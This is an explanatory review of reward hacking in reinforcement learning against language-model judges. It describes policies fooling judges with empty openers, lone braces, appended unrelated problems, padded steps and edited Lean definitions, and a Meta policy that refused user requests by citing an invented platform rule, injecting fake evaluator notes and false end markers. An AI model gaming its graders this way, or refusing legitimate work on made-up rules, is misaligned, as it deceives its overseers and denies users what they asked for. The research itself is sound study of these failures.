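Zhao and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps by prompting the judge to explain its comparison step by step before giving a verdict. They sampled five judgments for each response and took the majority verdict. This cut the 72B judge's average false positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7B judge's from 12.6% to 40.4%. In a separate test, they kept the original prompt but removed the question, so the judge saw only the response and the reference answer.

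| Benchmark | 72B, standard | 72B, reasoning and votes | 72B, no question | 7B, standard | 7B, reasoning and votes | 7B, no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 34.6% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 34.5% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 23.9% | 2.3% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 87.6% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 81.0% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 51.6% | 6.1% |
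| AIME | 54.0% | 38.1% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.0% |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the response. They occasionally saw Claude 4 do this. If this explanation is right, removing the question helps because the judge no longer has a problem to solve and has to look at the response.

The results with reasoning fit this hypothesis well. A judge that solves the problem itself will usually reach the reference answer on easy problems and seldom on hard ones. The 7B judge's error rate falls from 88% on GSM8K's school word problems to 52% on MATH and 4% on the AIME, and the error rates of the 72B judge and the two Llama judges fall in the same order. The hypothesis would also explain why reasoning did so much harm to the 7B judge on GSM8K, since a small model can often solve a word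 problem in a paragraph but not in a single word. Zhao and colleagues did not analyse the rationales, so this is an inference. If it is right, a rationale could contain only correct mathematics and still be unsound, because none of it supports the claim that the response was correct.

The hypothesis is less convincing for judges that give their verdict immediately. The 72B judge approved "Solution" on 91% of AIME problems, and it seems very unlikely that it had solved that many before writing its first word. It may instead have been reacting to seeing a question beside a fitting reference answer, which removing the question would also prevent. Neither explanation accounts for the result on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-domain questions, where the 72B judge still approved half of the empty responses without seeing the question.

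Removing the question can also make answers harder to judge. For example, whether "180" matches "3 hours" depends on whether the question asked for minutes. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out for mathematics but warn that judges often need it in other subjects.

The experiment introduced reasoning and voting together, so it cannot separate their effects. If the five judgments were independent, a majority vote would approve an empty response 16% of the time when a single judgment approves it 30% of the time. The majority's rate would be 84% when the single-judgment rate is 70%, and 99% when it is 90%. Voting would therefore reduce errors that a single judgment makes less than half the time and increase those it makes more than half the time. The sampling in this experiment used little randomness, so the five judgments were probably much alike and voting may have changed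 little.

Reasoning reduced the average rate for both Llama judges, from 81% to about 69% for the larger and from 77% to about 42% for the smaller. These rates are still very high for a source of rewards. The comparison used ten fixed responses, and nobody trained a policy against the reasoning versions of these judges.

### Training a judge to reject empty answers

Zhao and colleagues proposed training a judge on many empty responses labelled as failures. They drew 20,000 questions at random from an existing set of 160,000 judged responses. GPT-4o-mini wrote a step-by-step solution to each, and they kept only the first sentence, typically something like "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average". They labelled all of these sentences NO and checked that none matched the ten test phrases. They then trained two Qwen2.5 models, which they called Master-RMs, on the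 combined 180,000 examples.

The 7B version had an average false positive rate of 0.1% and a highest rate of 2.9%. For the 32B version, the rates were 0.8% and 5.4%. Neither became too strict with real answers, and the 7B version agreed with human judgments as closely as GPT-4o did.

The 20,000 fragments account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM is the same 7B base model trained on only the original 160,000 examples, and that training cut its average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the fragments cut the rate further, to 0.1%. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which had approved "Thought Process:" in the collapsed run, labelled the 160,000 examples. Its labels on ordinary responses were evidently good enough to train a judge much more resistant than itself.

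Zhao and colleagues did not report training a policy against a Master-RM. A policy tries many thousands of responses and repeats whatever is rewarded, so it might find an exploit that doesn't resemble an opening sentence. Zhao and colleagues suggest studying phrases from the end of a solution, such as those that signal self-checking. The Master-RMs also output only YES or NO, so their success does not show that the same training would fix a judge that writes rationales.

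In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) tested the 7B Master-RM on a large pool of new strings. Submitted alone, at least one string was accepted as correct on 2 to 10% of questions, depending on the benchmark. For the ten original phrases together, the figure was at most 0.02%. When they attached the new strings to an actual wrong solution, none of them led the Master-RM to accept it.

They also trained policies against a different repaired judge. To make it, they fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on examples that included realistic wrong answers and strings that had fooled judges, all labelled as failures. Each run trained a policy with half a billion parameters on mathematics, with ten runs against the original judge and ten against the repaired one. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge approved at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000. Five runs with the original judge collapsed, and none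 with the repaired one did. The average number of wrongly approved answers fell from 655 to 42. This is good evidence that the approach can work during actual training, but the policy was very small and each run lasted only 500 steps.

### Reasoning judges that invented an answer

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) saw a policy exploit a judge that did write rationales. They began with rule-based checkers, which almost never accept a wrong answer but rejected about 14% of correct ones because of differences in notation. They therefore added a judge to re-examine the answers the rules rejected. A 7B policy trained with a general-purpose 1.5B reasoning model as the judge averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the rules alone.

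They then tried to improve the judge by fine-tuning it on its own rationales, keeping only those whose verdicts matched GPT-4o's. Among correct answers that the rules had rejected, the share the judge recognised rose from 49% to 62%, and its approvals also became more reliable. But after about 450 steps of policy training, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell sharply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of gibberish. Even the best version from this run scored only 55.6%. A similar run on science questions left the policy at 35.9% on a graduate-level test, slightly below its 36.4% before training.

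Huang and colleagues print two of the judge's rationales, and anyone reading them during the run would have seen the problem. In the first, the question was 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy answered "{". The judge wrote that the policy had given the set {0.3}, and that this was correct because a set containing one number is equivalent to that number. The policy had never written 0.3, and a set containing a number is not the same as the number. In the second, the judge copied out a line of gibberish and declared it equivalent to 2039191 without giving a reason.

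Filtering by verdict could not have prevented this. The fine-tuning examples came from a capable model's attempts at the problems, so a judge could pass the filter without ever having to reject a lone brace.

Huang and colleagues also ran the experiment with xVerify, a 3B judge that other researchers had fine-tuned to give its verdict without reasoning. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and the policy kept improving. In a separate test with 13 kinds of deceptive answer, xVerify accepted 0.4% on average, compared with 18.8% for the fine-tuned reasoning judge. Huang and colleagues argue that when a judge writes a rationale before its verdict, the response has more text to influence. This explanation is plausible, and Multi-sub RM's low error rates fit it, but xVerify was also twice the size of the reasoning judge and had different training data.

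Huang and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning itself made the reasoning judge easier to fool is less secure. The fine-tuned judge accepted more of the deceptive answers than the model it started from, which accepted 12.3%. However, they included the question in the prompt for fine-tuned judges and left it out when measuring the accuracy of untrained ones. If they did the same in the deception test, this difference could account for some of the increase. It could also help explain why Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of the deceptive answers in their test, although Zhao and colleagues had found it easy to fool.

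Whether a policy learns to hack General-Verifier can depend heavily on the rest of the training set-up. Huang and colleagues ran it after their rule-based checker to train a 7B policy and saw no reward hacking. When Li and colleagues used it as the only source of reward for a much smaller policy, all five runs collapsed, and about half of all answers were false positives. The policy's responses often stopped before reaching a result, and General-Verifier supplied the missing answer in its own rationale and then approved it.

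### The case for a reasoning verifier

*Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), ByteDance's technical report on a reasoning model, takes the opposite view. According to the report, policies may exploit loopholes in a judge that does not reason, and detailed reasoning makes this "more difficult". ByteDance built two judges to compare answers with a reference. Seed-Verifier outputs YES or NO, while Seed-Thinking-Verifier first writes out a detailed comparison, which it learned to do through reinforcement learning alongside mathematics problems.

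The evidence it gives is about accuracy. On 456 answers that people had labelled by hand, the reasoning judge was right 99.3% of the time and Seed-Verifier 82.7%. ByteDance chose these answers because Seed-Verifier could not handle them consistently, so the gap overstates the difference on ordinary answers. On the training examples, the reasoning judge was more than 99% accurate and Seed-Verifier more than 98%. Reasoning clearly helps with cases such as 2^19 and 524288, which are the same number but which Seed-Verifier sometimes marked YES and sometimes NO.

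None of this measures how well a judge holds up when a policy is trained against it. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge had also become more accurate before the policy learned to fool it. ByteDance's reasoning judge was probably far more capable than that 1.5B model, so it might well have rejected an answer that was only a brace. But ByteDance's report does not compare policies trained against its two judges, and later experiments at Meta produced exploits that worked even on a judge that reasoned at length.

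## Two mathematics checkers: one misled by an added problem, one that invented errors

The judges in the last section had a reference answer to compare with the policy's response. Without one, a judge has to check the reasoning, and in mathematics a reader can tell whether the judge's reasons are true. Two projects from late 2025 trained judges to check mathematical reasoning, and the judges had opposite faults. One approved failed solutions when the policy added an unrelated problem to them. The other could give a flawed proof the right score while citing errors that the proof did not contain.

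### Sixteen checks and a vote

A process reward model marks each step of a solution, so training one requires a label for every step. PRM800K, the best-known set, has about 800,000 labels made by people but covers only 12,000 problems. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) produced step labels without annotators or reference answers. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. A 32-billion-parameter model then checked every solution 16 times, writing a short rationale for each step and marking it correct or incorrect. A majority vote decided the consensus mark for each step. The researchers randomly picked one of the checks that matched the consensus at every step and used it, with its rationales, as a training example.

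This filter is stricter than one that checks only the verdict, because a model guessing at random would match all eight marks of an eight-step solution only once in 256 attempts. A model that approves everything still passes whenever the consensus finds no error, and the vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the 16 checks share. Rahman and colleagues marked 788 steps without seeing the labels. The consensus matched their marks on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

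Rahman and colleagues trained three judges from one 14-billion-parameter model. The first gives only a yes or no for the whole solution, the second marks each step before giving the verdict, and the third also writes a rationale before each mark. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, the judge that only marks steps scored 67.5 out of 100 and the one that writes rationales scored 65.7. Both did slightly worse, at 66.4 and 63.2, when the model writing the training checks had seen the correct final answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that seeing the answer made that model tend to pass flawed steps when the solution's final answer was right and fail sound steps when it was wrong.

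### A matrix after the answer

They then used the judges to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no". With either judge that marks steps, the average reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on two sets of competition problems fell to nearly zero. With the judge that gives only a verdict, training went well until about step 400 and then collapsed in the same way.

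One response shows how the policy earned the reward. The problem describes Aya, who walks nine kilometres and stops at a coffee shop, and asks how many minutes her outing takes at a certain speed. The policy correctly worked out that her original speed was 2.5 kilometres per hour, but gave 2.5 as its final answer instead of 204 minutes. It then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, which nobody had asked for, and repeated the multiplication. The judge gave the response full marks.

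According to Rahman and colleagues, the judge graded the added problem instead of the real one. The matrix multiplication is correct, so every line of a rationale about it could be true and still not justify the grade on the real problem. The policy could also reuse the trick on any problem, since an easy exercise that it can always solve works just as well after a question about geometry or probability.

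Rahman and colleagues fixed this with a formatting rule, without changing the judge. A response now receives no reward unless it has exactly one answer field and one boxed result, with no text after the answer. The rule does not make the judge better at noticing which problem a solution addresses, and a policy could in principle solve an irrelevant problem before its answer instead. The researchers nevertheless report stable training with the rule in place.

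### Why splitting and merging steps pay

A judge that marks every step can also supply a more detailed reward. Rahman and colleagues tried this formula, where n is the number of steps, k is the number the judge approves, and y is 1 for a favourable verdict and 0 otherwise:

reward = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

Suppose a failed solution has ten steps and the judge rejects two of them. Its reward is 0.4 × 8/10 = 0.32. If the policy splits the eight good steps into 38 smaller ones and leaves the two bad steps alone, the reward rises to 0.4 × 38/40 = 0.38. The extra 0.06 is small compared with the 0.6 for a favourable verdict, but it matters on a hard problem, where every solution in the group may fail. If three failed solutions get 0.32 and a fourth gets 0.38, GRPO gives the first three an advantage of −0.58 each and the fourth +1.73. It would give the same advantages if three solutions got 0 and one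 got 1, so training reinforces the padding as strongly as it would reinforce the only correct solution.

The policy learned to pad its solutions. At training step 80, it solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps, and by step 270 it took 39 to reach the same answer. The additions include lines such as "Consider the number 17_b in base b." The longer version contains an error: it lists 14 among the divisors of 56 that are greater than 16, then discards it two steps later. If the judge caught this error, the penalty would be 0.4/39, or about 0.01. The same error in the 19-step version would carry about twice the penalty.

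Another formula, which Rahman and colleagues took from earlier work, had the opposite effect. Each step earns +1/K if the judge approves it and −1/K if not, where K is the number of steps. A flawless ten-step solution therefore earns 0.1 per step, and a flawless one-step solution earns 1. The totals are equal, but the method then standardises individual step rewards across the group.

For example, in a group of two flawless solutions, one with ten steps and one with a single step, the eleven step rewards have a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.26. The single step's reward is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and each of the other ten is 0.32 standard deviations below it. The method gives each token the sum of these standardised rewards from its own step to the end of the solution. That sum is +3.2 for tokens in the one-step solution and −3.2 for tokens in the first step of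 the ten-step one. These sums make up a fifth of the final advantage. The rest comes from the verdict, which is the same for both solutions, so training favours the one-step solution.

The policy began to put its whole solution into one step. The judge usually split that step into parts, though it was not instructed to, and approved the first part, which was enough to earn the positive reward.

A third method used the marks to decide which parts of a solution to train on. It ignored steps that the judge had approved in an unsuccessful solution or rejected in a successful one. It had the best accuracy on three benchmarks, 44.0% compared with 41.1% for a reward based on the verdict alone. But without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions kept getting longer. The judge flagged few errors in the long ones, so the marks barely affected training.

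Other researchers have had similar trouble. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a policy for the proportion of correct steps before the first error a judge detected. The policy learned to write only the steps it was very likely to get right and to skip the uncertain ones. Its accuracy rose early and then stalled. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that adding up step scores made training collapse by step 25, while scoring a solution by roughly its worst step kept training stable for more than 200 steps. Adding steps cannot raise a minimum score, but the policy still learned to exploit the reward by step 270. Supplying correct answers for a tenth of the problems reduced the hacking.

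Ding and colleagues adopted a method that gives the judge much less power. A wrong final answer gets a reward of −1 whatever the judge writes. A right answer gets 1, or 0 if the judge finds a flaw in the steps. The policy can still raise its reward by hiding a flaw, but not by misleading the judge about a wrong answer. This method needs an answer key, which Rahman and colleagues were trying to do without.

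### Better results than the answer key

For their main result, Rahman and colleagues kept the formatting rule and went back to rewarding the verdict alone. The policy trained with the rationale-writing judge averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained with true answers and 34.5% for the starting model. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 questions each, but averaging 16 attempts at every question gives a similar gap, 45.2% to 41.4%.

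One likely reason is that an answer key rewards a correct answer even when the steps are wrong, while a judge can withhold the reward. Ding and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter checker, which flagged flawed steps behind 20 to 40% of the correct answers from three models. The judge was also trained on the output of a model larger than the policy, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge.

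The written rationales seem to have helped too. With the judge that marks steps without explaining them, the policy averaged 44.1%, or 40.3% over 16 attempts. This judge had scored higher on ProcessBench, so static accuracy ranked the two judges in the wrong order for training. The rationales did not protect the judge when responses could take any form. It collapsed within 100 steps, while the judge that gave only a verdict lasted until about step 400.

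Voting worked much less well as a direct source of reward. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded the policy for agreeing with the most common answer among its own 16 solutions, it initially did about as well as a policy trained on the true answers. After 150 steps its accuracy collapsed, because it had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. The policy could not influence the votes used for the judge's training examples, because those votes came before its training began.

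### A grader that could invent errors

Many mathematical tasks require a proof, which has no final answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Mathematicians scored the training proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The judge writes an analysis describing any faults, then gives its own score, s′. If the output is in the right format, the judge's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematicians' score.

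Suppose a proof is correct except that its sixth step divides by a quantity that might be zero, and the mathematicians score it 0.5. A judge that misses the division, wrongly claims that an inequality in the second step is false, and also scores the proof 0.5 receives the full reward. Shao and colleagues identified this as a critical weakness of their first reward, a form of verdict-only training. Anyone who revised the proof on the judge's advice would rewrite a correct step and leave the division unfixed.

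Their solution was a meta-judge, a second model that grades the judge's analysis. They call the process meta-verification. Mathematicians graded a set of analyses, and the meta-judge learned to predict their grades through the same kind of reinforcement learning. An analysis gets 0 if all the faults it cites are invalid and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if it cites no invalid faults, expresses itself accurately, and gives a score that fits its findings. The judge's reward then became a product:

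R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

The first factor is 1 for a correctly formatted response and 0 otherwise, the second is the old reward for the score, and the third is the meta-judge's grade. The judge that invented a false inequality now receives a reward of 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

After training with this reward, the average grade of the judge's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores were as accurate as before. However, the meta-judge that gave these grades had also supplied the training reward, so some of the rise could itself be overoptimisation. New grades from mathematicians would have been better evidence.

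The meta-judge also does not penalise a judge for missing errors. It is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious ones, so only the reward for the score discourages the judge from missing them. In the example, a judge that finds nothing wrong and gives the proof a 1 earns 0.5 for the score and 1 from the meta-judge, for a combined reward of 0.5. A judge that gives the correct score of 0.5 but cites one real fault and one invented one also earns 0.5. If the judge cannot find the real fault in a proof like this, it earns more by approving the proof than by inventing a fault.

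### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges reject a bad proof for the wrong reason. Mathematicians marked the errors in 888 model-written proofs at university level, and 11 models were tested as judges, first on the verdict alone and then on the verdict and reasons together. Counting the reasons lowered the average success rate on invalid proofs by 12.3 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% of them with a proper justification. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore showed spurious correctness, or at least incomplete reasons.

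The same model also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a harmless omission or unusual notation as an error. A smaller open model, Intern-S2-Preview, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones, compared with 112 for GPT-5.5. A policy trained against the stricter judge would lose reward for some valid proofs, while one trained against the more lenient judge would be rewarded for far more invalid ones.

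Kong and colleagues then trained two versions of Intern-S2-Preview, one rewarded for its verdict alone and the other for both its verdict and its reasons. The first rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs and the second 72.1%. Both were about equally accurate on valid proofs. This suggests that checking the rationale can also improve the verdict, which Shao and colleagues had not found. But the test used only 94 proofs, so the difference amounts to fewer than five proofs.

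### From grader to prover

Shao and colleagues used their judge to train a policy that writes proofs. They had noticed that when a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws. They therefore made the policy assess its own proof and rewarded it for both the proof and the assessment. The judge's score for the proof counts for 0.76 of the reward. The remaining 0.24 is multiplied by how close the policy's own score is to the judge's and by the grade that meta-verification gives the policy's assessment.

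| Judge's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Policy's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Reports no faults | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Cites real faults | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | Reports no faults | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | Cites real faults | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | Reports no faults | 0.00 |

Admitting a fault always earns more reward than denying it, and repairing the fault earns still more. But a self-assessment counts as honest if it agrees with the judge's score, so a policy would lose reward by admitting an error the judge had missed.

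Mathematicians who marked the final system's proofs found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. A policy that had mainly learned to get high scores from its judge would not have done this well with outside markers, although the system also used a lot of computing power during the test. It started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds.

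These results do not show how much of the success came from meta-verification, because Shao and colleagues report no prover trained without it. The experiment is also hard to repeat. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) point out in *QED-Nano* that the training data and reward functions are unavailable and that the method needs human judgments at several stages. They trained their own small prover with a different kind of judge, which follows a marking scheme that Gemini 3 Pro wrote for each problem. The scheme lists what earns points, what earns none and where to deduct marks, so the judge has less to decide.

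### What checks the meta-judge

At first, mathematicians checked whether the cited faults were real. Shao and colleagues argue that a model can learn to do this from fewer examples than it needs to learn to find faults from scratch, because the task is easier. This is plausible for proofs, where a cited fault points to a particular line. Kong and colleagues made the task even easier by giving their meta-judge the mathematicians' notes on each proof, which exist only for proofs that an expert has already marked. With these notes, the meta-judge agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

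In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the mathematicians with an automatic procedure. The judge analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-judge assessed every analysis that reported a fault. If the meta-judge upheld enough of the harshest analyses, the proof received their score. If no analysis found a legitimate fault, the proof received a 1. The researchers say the labels agreed well with expert opinion, but they give no figure. Repeated checks help with faults that the judge finds only occasionally. If the judge never finds a proof's fault, the proof is labelled 1, and the next version of the judge is trained to treat it as correct.

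A formal proof checker could provide a standard that doesn't depend on another language model. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a model write each step of a proof in both prose and Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. If the Lean version of a step failed, they labelled the prose version and everything after it incorrect. The judge marks each step as correct or incorrect, and its reward for these marks is the share of correct steps it recognises multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it catches. If a proof goes wrong partway through, the judge therefore earns nothing for its marks by approving every step or rejecting every step. After training on about 10,000 proofs, a 4-billion-parameter judge marked every step correctly in 75% of test proofs, up from 48% before training.

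Lean checks only the formal version of a proof, where a step can fail because of a coding mistake even when the mathematics is right. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used a second model to filter out these cases, then had Claude Opus 5 check proofs without seeing their labels. Of 47 proofs labelled incorrect, Claude found an error in only 27. The team removed the least reliable categories of failure, but in the two largest remaining categories, Claude still considered 13 of 30 rejected steps sound. Lean also checks the proof's steps, not the judge's rationale, so a judge can reach the right label for a bad reason.

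Rewards for the rationale and rewards from Lean can both be hacked. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a judge rewarded for matching human critiques learned to repeat the same critique over and over, which raised its reward for reasons while its verdicts got worse. The prover in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) earned its reward by passing Lean's checks, and its success rate jumped at around step 80 of training. The reward program checked that the target theorem was unchanged but let the prover edit the definitions and commands around it. The developers had to add a stricter inspection of the whole file before the reward measured real proofs again. Meta-judges for essays or advice lack even this kind of checker, because there is no proof to check.

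## Meta's reasoning judges and a policy that learned to refuse

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, trained policies on open-ended requests such as essays and advice. They compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that only give a score. The gold judge scored the policies trained with reasoning judges far higher. But when the researchers read one high-scoring policy's answers, they found that it had stopped writing what users asked for.

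### Labels, judges and policies

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Liu and colleagues chose it partly because its reasoning is visible, so smaller judges could learn from it. They also planned to train Qwen3 judges and wanted to avoid the bias that a gold judge from the same family might bring. The gold judge scored answers from various language models to a broad mix of requests, using whole numbers from 0 to 9. After filtering, about 164,000 scored examples remained.

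Non-reasoning judges with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to output the score directly. Reasoning judges with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters started with distillation from the gold judge's reasoning and scores, and then trained with GRPO. The GRPO reward compared the judge's score ŝ with the gold score s:

reward = 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81

An error of one point reduces the reward by about 0.01, and an error of three points reduces it by about 0.11. An invalid score gets a reward of −1. The reward does not depend on the reasoning, so this stage is verdict-only training. It mainly cut malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%, which suggests that the judges had learned most of their judging ability by imitating the gold judge.

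The judges' prompt already contained defences, because policies in preliminary runs had learned to write text aimed at the judge. Liu and colleagues put markers around each answer and told the judge to treat everything between them as part of the answer. They also added a rule that an answer crafted to get a high score should count as very poor.

They trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on about 117,000 requests that the judges had not seen. GRPO training ran for up to 1,200 steps and compared eight answers to each request. The reward was the judge's expected score, so a judge that gave equal probability to 6 and 7 would award 6.5. This separates answers that would otherwise get the same whole number. During training, the gold judge also scored each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out requests.

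### Judges that only gave a score

Non-reasoning judges of every size led to overoptimisation. Most of the policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores fell. With larger judges the decline generally came later and from a higher peak.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar effect of size with an answer key instead of a gold judge. Wang trained a policy with half a billion parameters on school word problems against judges that answered yes or no. Late in training, a Qwen2.5 judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 99% of the policy's wrong answers, one with 3 billion accepted 86%, and one with 7 billion accepted 47%, up from 16% at the start. Size helped only within a family, since a 7-billion-parameter judge from the OLMo 2 family accepted 89%.

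Liu and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty would prevent the decline, using their 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy. They tried weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the policy overoptimised at every weight. Gao and colleagues had also found that the penalty brought no benefit when measured by the gold standard. Liu and colleagues did not test the penalty with a reasoning judge, so their results don't show whether it would have prevented the exploit that those judges produced.

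### A rising gold score

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the policies again came close to the maximum training score, but their gold scores also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge reached a higher gold score than those trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size, but their gold scores then declined.

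On these curves alone, reasoning seems to protect a judge against overoptimisation, although *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reached the opposite ranking in creative writing. Static accuracy would not have predicted the difference. Liu and colleagues measured it as agreement with the gold judge, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance agreement. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge 85.9, yet the gold score collapsed with the non-reasoning judge and climbed with the reasoning judge.

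They then read 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. In the example they print, from step 1,100, a user asks for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy refuses, citing a made-up platform rule against writing essays, and offers help with other things. It then marks the response as finished and adds what looks like an evaluator's note praising the refusal. Finally, it writes out the rule, which forbids exactly what the user requested, and repeats many times that the request broke it.

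Like the added matrix problem in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the refusal works for almost any request, because the policy only has to insert the topic into the invented rule. A judge that accepts the rule then assesses whether the refusal was correct instead of whether the essay is good.

The sudden acceleration might have prompted someone to look at the answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the policies discovered an effective strategy at that point. They don't say how much of the slower, earlier rise came from better answers.

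### How the gold judge reached a 9

The published reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge, shows how the refusal earned full marks. The judge restates the request, then writes that "the policy" disallows a 350-word essay. It notes that the answer refuses, gives a clear reason and offers alternatives. It cites the instruction that an answer should contain neither more nor less than the user asked for, and concludes that a refusal satisfies this because the essay was forbidden. It then states that there is no adversarial content and gives a score of 9.

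The judge's rationale is unsound because the ban on essays does not exist. If it did, most of the argument would be reasonable, since a polite refusal with alternatives would be a good answer. Checking only whether each step follows from the one before would not reveal the problem. A reader also has to ask where the ban came from. The judge's instructions mention no usage policy, so the only source is the text it was supposed to be scoring.

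The false end marker also seems to have worked. When the gold judge describes the answer, it quotes only the opening refusal. It treats the invented policy as background information, although its instructions defined the answer as everything between the real markers.

The false premise appears openly in the rationale, unlike the hidden cues in earlier tests, so the rationale is probably faithful on this point. However, Liu and colleagues did not check whether deleting the invented policy would lower the score.

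Liu and colleagues tried to fix the prompt by changing its format, content and structure and adding rules against this specific pattern. They also put rules in the system message, which a model should give more weight than the text it is judging. OpenAI had already trained the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, to resist prompt injection, in which text inside a document is written to look like instructions. The judge still failed to detect the exploit.

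Simpler self-praise may be easier to catch. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that learned to claim that its answers were correct or met the marking criteria. The researchers searched for answers with such claims and had Qwen3-32B regrade them, quoting supporting text for each criterion. The average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. In Meta's example, the invented rule gives the judge a reason to agree with the praise, which may explain why warnings did not help.

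### Success on a public benchmark

The exploit also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that the policy had not trained on. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* introduced the original version, in which a language model judges answers to 500 difficult prompts drawn from real conversations. Version 2 has 500 "hard prompts", mainly on software and mathematics, and 250 creative writing prompts. The judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model, so a score of 50% means the model matches the baseline. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge and adjusted the scores for length and formatting.

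| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama policy, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama policy, scoring reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The policy that had learned to refuse scored 89.6% in creative writing, above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, which were among the leading models of 2025. It scored only 39.1% on hard prompts, still far above a 70-billion-parameter model from its own family. GPT-4.1, which was not used in the policy's training, judged the answers by comparing them in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time.

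The policies that started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues suggest that the starting models explain the difference, but they give no scores for these policies. The refusals they print come from the Llama policy, so we cannot tell how the Qwen policies raised their gold scores.

### An invented request

The other Llama policy in the table trained against a judge that chooses the better of two answers. Each answer's reward was the share of the other seven answers in its group that it beat. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size, and training took about six times as long as with a scoring judge, so Liu and colleagues tried only one policy. As before, the gold judge's ratings of the policy rose with a reasoning judge and eventually fell with a non-reasoning one.

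This policy mostly attempted the task and then rewrote the user's request. In the published example, a user wants a Python script that saves a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. The policy writes a script, then adds a fake version of the request that requires two particular headings, the exact code it has already given and a specific final word. It then writes an answer that meets those requirements and announces the end of the text over many lines.

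GPT-4.1 treated the additions as the user's requirements. It criticised the competing script, from OpenAI's o3-mini, for lacking the headings and the final word, and rated the policy's answer significantly better. The policy's script would not run, because it calls a screenshot function that MoviePy, the video library it uses, does not provide.

Arena-Hard has a safeguard that might have caught this. On hard prompts, the judge must write its own answer before assessing the two it was given. But GPT-4.1 copied the policy's script as its own answer, including the invented headings.

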